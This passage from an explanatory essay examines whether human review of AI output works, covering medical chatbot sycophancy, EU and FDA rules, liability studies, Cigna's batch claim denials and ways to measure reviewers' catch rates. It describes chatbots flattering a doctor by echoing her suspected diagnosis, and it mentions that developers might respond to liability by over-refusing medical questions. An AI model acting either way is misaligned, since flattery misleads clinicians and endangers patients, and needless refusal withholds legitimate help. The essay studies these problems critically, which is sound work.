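Fear of being sued can also push doctors to use chatbots in the way that makes sycophancy most harmful. Legal scholars writing in *JAMA*, as described by MedTech Dive, point out that the law protects physicians who follow the standard of care. A doctor therefore has an incentive to use AI only to confirm what she has already decided. If she tells a sycophantic chatbot her decision and asks whether it agrees, it will say yes, and her notes will show a second opinion that wasn't independent. In a paper reported by Medical Economics (2025), researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin warn that AI assistance could increase both physicians' liability and their emotional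 strain.

Lawton and colleagues suggest that the AI could predict what would happen under each treatment instead of recommending one, and leave the doctor and patient to discuss the options. This might also reduce sycophancy, since a tool that always sets out the risks of a blood clot alongside those of pneumonia can't simply endorse pneumonia. They also describe a more advanced system that talks with both the patient and the clinician, either of whom could then persuade it to drop a correct answer.

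### What European law requires of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate," to understand its limits, monitor it for faults and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Those people must also be able to override its output or stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*).

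These duties make oversight possible, but they don't require anyone to show that it works. A hospital could train a doctor, warn her about automation bias and give her an override button, and she might still approve every wrong draft. Awareness is a weak remedy, since wrong advice lowered the scores even of physicians with AI training in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

Regulators could interpret the article more strictly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A checklist can establish that a hospital has appointed and trained a reviewer, but finding out which errors she catches requires an experiment. Experiments cost far more, and their results may not apply to a busier ward or a newer model.

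The choice is still open because the duty has not yet taken effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed it. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, also lists human oversight among the postponed duties. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies more time to spell out how companies can comply, and their standards could still require a measured catch rate.

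Enforcement will be divided. The European Union's amending law gives the EU's AI Office power over many products whose maker also built the underlying model, including the power to inspect premises, demand access to systems and appoint independent experts. These powers would be enough to run a test with planted errors. But the office's exclusive powers exclude AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and they mostly cover the companies that supply AI, not the organisations that use it. Those organisations set reviewers' workloads, which heavily affect how many errors reviewers catch.

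Some professional work falls outside Article 14. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps courts research and apply the law, but not the software a lawyer uses to draft a brief. Where the Act does apply, Gitau notes that it requires monitoring and traceability but doesn't settle how the clinician, the developer and the hospital should share responsibility for a wrong diagnosis.

### The American exemption for software a doctor can check

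In the US, a doctor's ability to check software can exempt the software from regulation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress created this exemption in 2016. Software that helps with clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
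3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that meets all four doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. The doctor's check in effect replaces the regulator's, so it matters a good deal whether she can do it.

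The FDA (2026) revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January and replaced that version on 29 January. For the fourth criterion, the guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in a patient's data. It excludes urgent decisions because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for them. This is a sensible response to automation bias and is stricter than anything in most companies' terms.

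But the guidance is not binding, and it doesn't recommend that developers show that clinicians catch errors. It says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases." The statutory criterion also depends on what the software is *intended* to let a professional do, so software can still qualify even if doctors accept its recommendations without reading the explanation.

The 2026 revision relaxed the rules somewhat. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* reports that a summary of the software's general approach now needs only enough detail for the intended professional to understand the basis of the recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the FDA moved its treatment of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, with little practical effect, and still hasn't defined which decisions are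 urgent.

More important for sycophancy, the FDA now says it won't enforce its device rules against software that gives a single answer if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples is a tool that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to name one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A chatbot may rate a clot as improbable precisely because it has adopted a doctor's suspicion of pneumonia. The exemption probably doesn't cover a case as urgent as a man with sudden chest pain, but it may cover someone who has been short of breath for weeks.

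The doctor could also review the stated basis for the chatbot's answer and find nothing wrong with it, because the cough and fever are real. She would need to know that her own remark had influenced the answer. The guidance asks developers to identify the inputs behind a recommendation, and the FDA could clarify that these include the user's opinion.

None of this helps the woman who asks about heartburn, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk products under separate policies. Covington notes that the revision still does not address decision tools for consumers.

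### Terms that leave the checking to the user

Companies also use contracts to make users responsible for checking output. Under OpenAI's terms of use from late 2024, users must evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before they use or share it. Where the law allows, the terms also limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the past year.

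It is reasonable for a company to tell users to check a chatbot's output, because it can't know whether someone will use a paragraph about chest pain in a novel or in a hospital. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI products tell users to check while giving them almost no means of doing so. A product could, for example, show a doctor how its answer changes when it ignores the diagnosis she suspects. The terms of use don't require evidence that users check anything, and the company has little financial reason to find out whether they do.

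### How the public divides the blame

Elish's argument suggests that people will blame a human more readily than a machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found some support for this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. When only the driver or only the car made a mistake, participants mainly blamed the one that made it. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the car less.

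In medicine, blame depends on whether the doctor agreed with the AI. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the rounded share who sided with the patient.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
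|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the problem, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist got little or no protection when the AI made the same mistake, and her position was much worse when the AI was right. The differences between the first two rows are small and could be due to chance. When participants learned that the AI often raised false alarms, the 73% figure fell to about 49%.

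An AI that disagrees with a doctor creates evidence against her if she turns out to be wrong, so a doctor or hospital that worried only about lawsuits would have some reason to prefer a sycophantic product that always agrees, even though it is worse for patients. However, the participants judged short written cases without lawyers, a judge's instructions or a discussion with other jurors. They also had no reason to suspect that the AI had copied the radiologist, whereas a patient's lawyer who obtained the chat could point out such copying.

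An earlier experiment suggests that doctors have a similar incentive to follow AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 US adults judge a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants thought better of the physician who accepted it. When it recommended unusual treatment, a physician who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment got no similar benefit. So the public doesn't automatically punish doctors for following AI, and it may judge them more harshly for overruling it.

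### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The clearest documented case of approval without review comes from health insurance. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes PxDx, a system used by the US insurer Cigna. The software compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for it, and flags claims that don't match. Company doctors then sign off on the denials in batches.

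According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute per claim. Many states require a doctor to be involved before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds, so the signatures had a legal purpose even if nobody opened the patients' files.

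Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, meant to speed up payment for routine procedures. It also pointed out that the review happened after treatment, so it did not stop anyone from receiving care. That matters, although a patient could still be left with the bill.

Speed alone doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. If the software matched codes correctly and the policy plainly excluded a test, a doctor who spent ten minutes on the claim would have reached the same result. But that means the doctor contributed nothing. The signature was a formality on claims that didn't need medical judgement, and any claims that did need it were denied without it.

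PxDx is relevant here because an outsider could see how long each approval took, although it is not a chatbot and had no user to flatter. Reviewers elsewhere face the same time pressure. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who oversee algorithms work to "a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through.

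### Does the threat of blame make people check?

Defenders of professional liability can reply that a lawyer who knows she will be held responsible for a fake citation has a reason to look it up. This is surely true of some lawyers, and there would probably be even less checking if nobody were answerable.

Current penalties may not be large enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama prison case decided in July 2025, federal judge Anna Manasco reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

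A rough calculation supports her view of fines. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600. If an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing a fake case, and a court notices and fines the lawyer half the time, then the expected loss from not checking is $75 at the median fine of $3,000. A lawyer who cared only about the fine wouldn't check. If getting caught also meant losing $40,000 in business from clients, the expected loss would be $1,075, and checking would be worthwhile. The probabilities are invented, but the calculation suggests that publicity and removal from a case deter more than a small fine does.

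The court records don't show whether penalties deter lawyers. US decisions involving lawyers rose about 15-fold from 2024 to 2025, but lawyers' use of AI was growing too. If they also filed 15 times as many AI-assisted documents, the number of cases per document hardly changed. The apparent decline during 2026, even if real, may be due to better tools rather than penalties. To measure deterrence, researchers could audit filings in similar courts before and after one of them adopted harsher penalties.

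Liability also encourages only the checks that protect a lawyer from punishment. She has good reason to look up the citations but little reason to ask the chatbot for the best case against her own side, because courts rarely punish weak arguments.

Doctors are in a different position, because a patient can sue over a missed blood clot whether or not a chatbot agreed with the diagnosis. This gives doctors a motive to catch sycophantic errors, but it doesn't help them identify which of their diagnoses are wrong. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order more scans for everyone, which would catch some clots but also cause needless radiation exposure and expense.

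The companies that train the models can do more about sycophancy than any single doctor. Making them bear part of the cost of errors would give them a reason to do it. Lawton and colleagues cite a proposal for clinicians and developers to share the risk through common insurance. But developers might respond by refusing to answer useful medical questions or by adding more disclaimers.

### Would outcomes change without the reviewer?

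Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for harm without giving them the power to prevent it. One way to apply their standard is to ask whether patients or clients would be worse off if the organisation released the AI's output without the reviewer.

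A hospital can test whether a reviewer improves a chatbot's drafts while keeping her in place. It can save each draft before she opens it, then ask independent experts to judge a random sample of drafts and approved versions without telling them which is which. If the approved versions are no better, her review isn't protecting patients. According to ProPublica's account of Cigna, removing the doctors would have changed almost nothing about the insurer's claim denials except whose name was on them.

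Three routine measurements can give an earlier warning:

| Measurement | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file | Reviewers who take longer may be no more accurate |
| Override rate | If it is near zero, the reviewer changes almost nothing | A high rate may include many right answers that she made worse |
| Catch rate on planted errors | The share of known mistakes that she stops | It will look too good if no planted error matches her own opinion |

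The override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is useful, because it counts needless changes along with corrections. Suppose two reviewers each read 10,000 drafts, of which 200 are wrong, and each changes 100, an override rate of 1%. The first corrects 60 wrong drafts and needlessly alters 40 right ones. The second picks drafts more or less at random, so she corrects only about two and needlessly alters about 98.

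Most software can already record times and edits, so these two measurements should be easy to collect, though planted errors take more work. An organisation with none of this data has little basis for blaming a reviewer for an error, because it doesn't know whether anyone in her job could have caught it.

The test also needs a comparison with no AI at all. A hospital might never have bought the software without a promise that a doctor would check every answer. If she catches almost nothing, removing her would barely change the results, so the hospital might overlook that her presence is the reason patients are exposed to the software's errors. If the software still does better than doctors working alone, using it may be worthwhile, but the hospital should then justify it by the software's own error rate and accept responsibility for the remaining errors.
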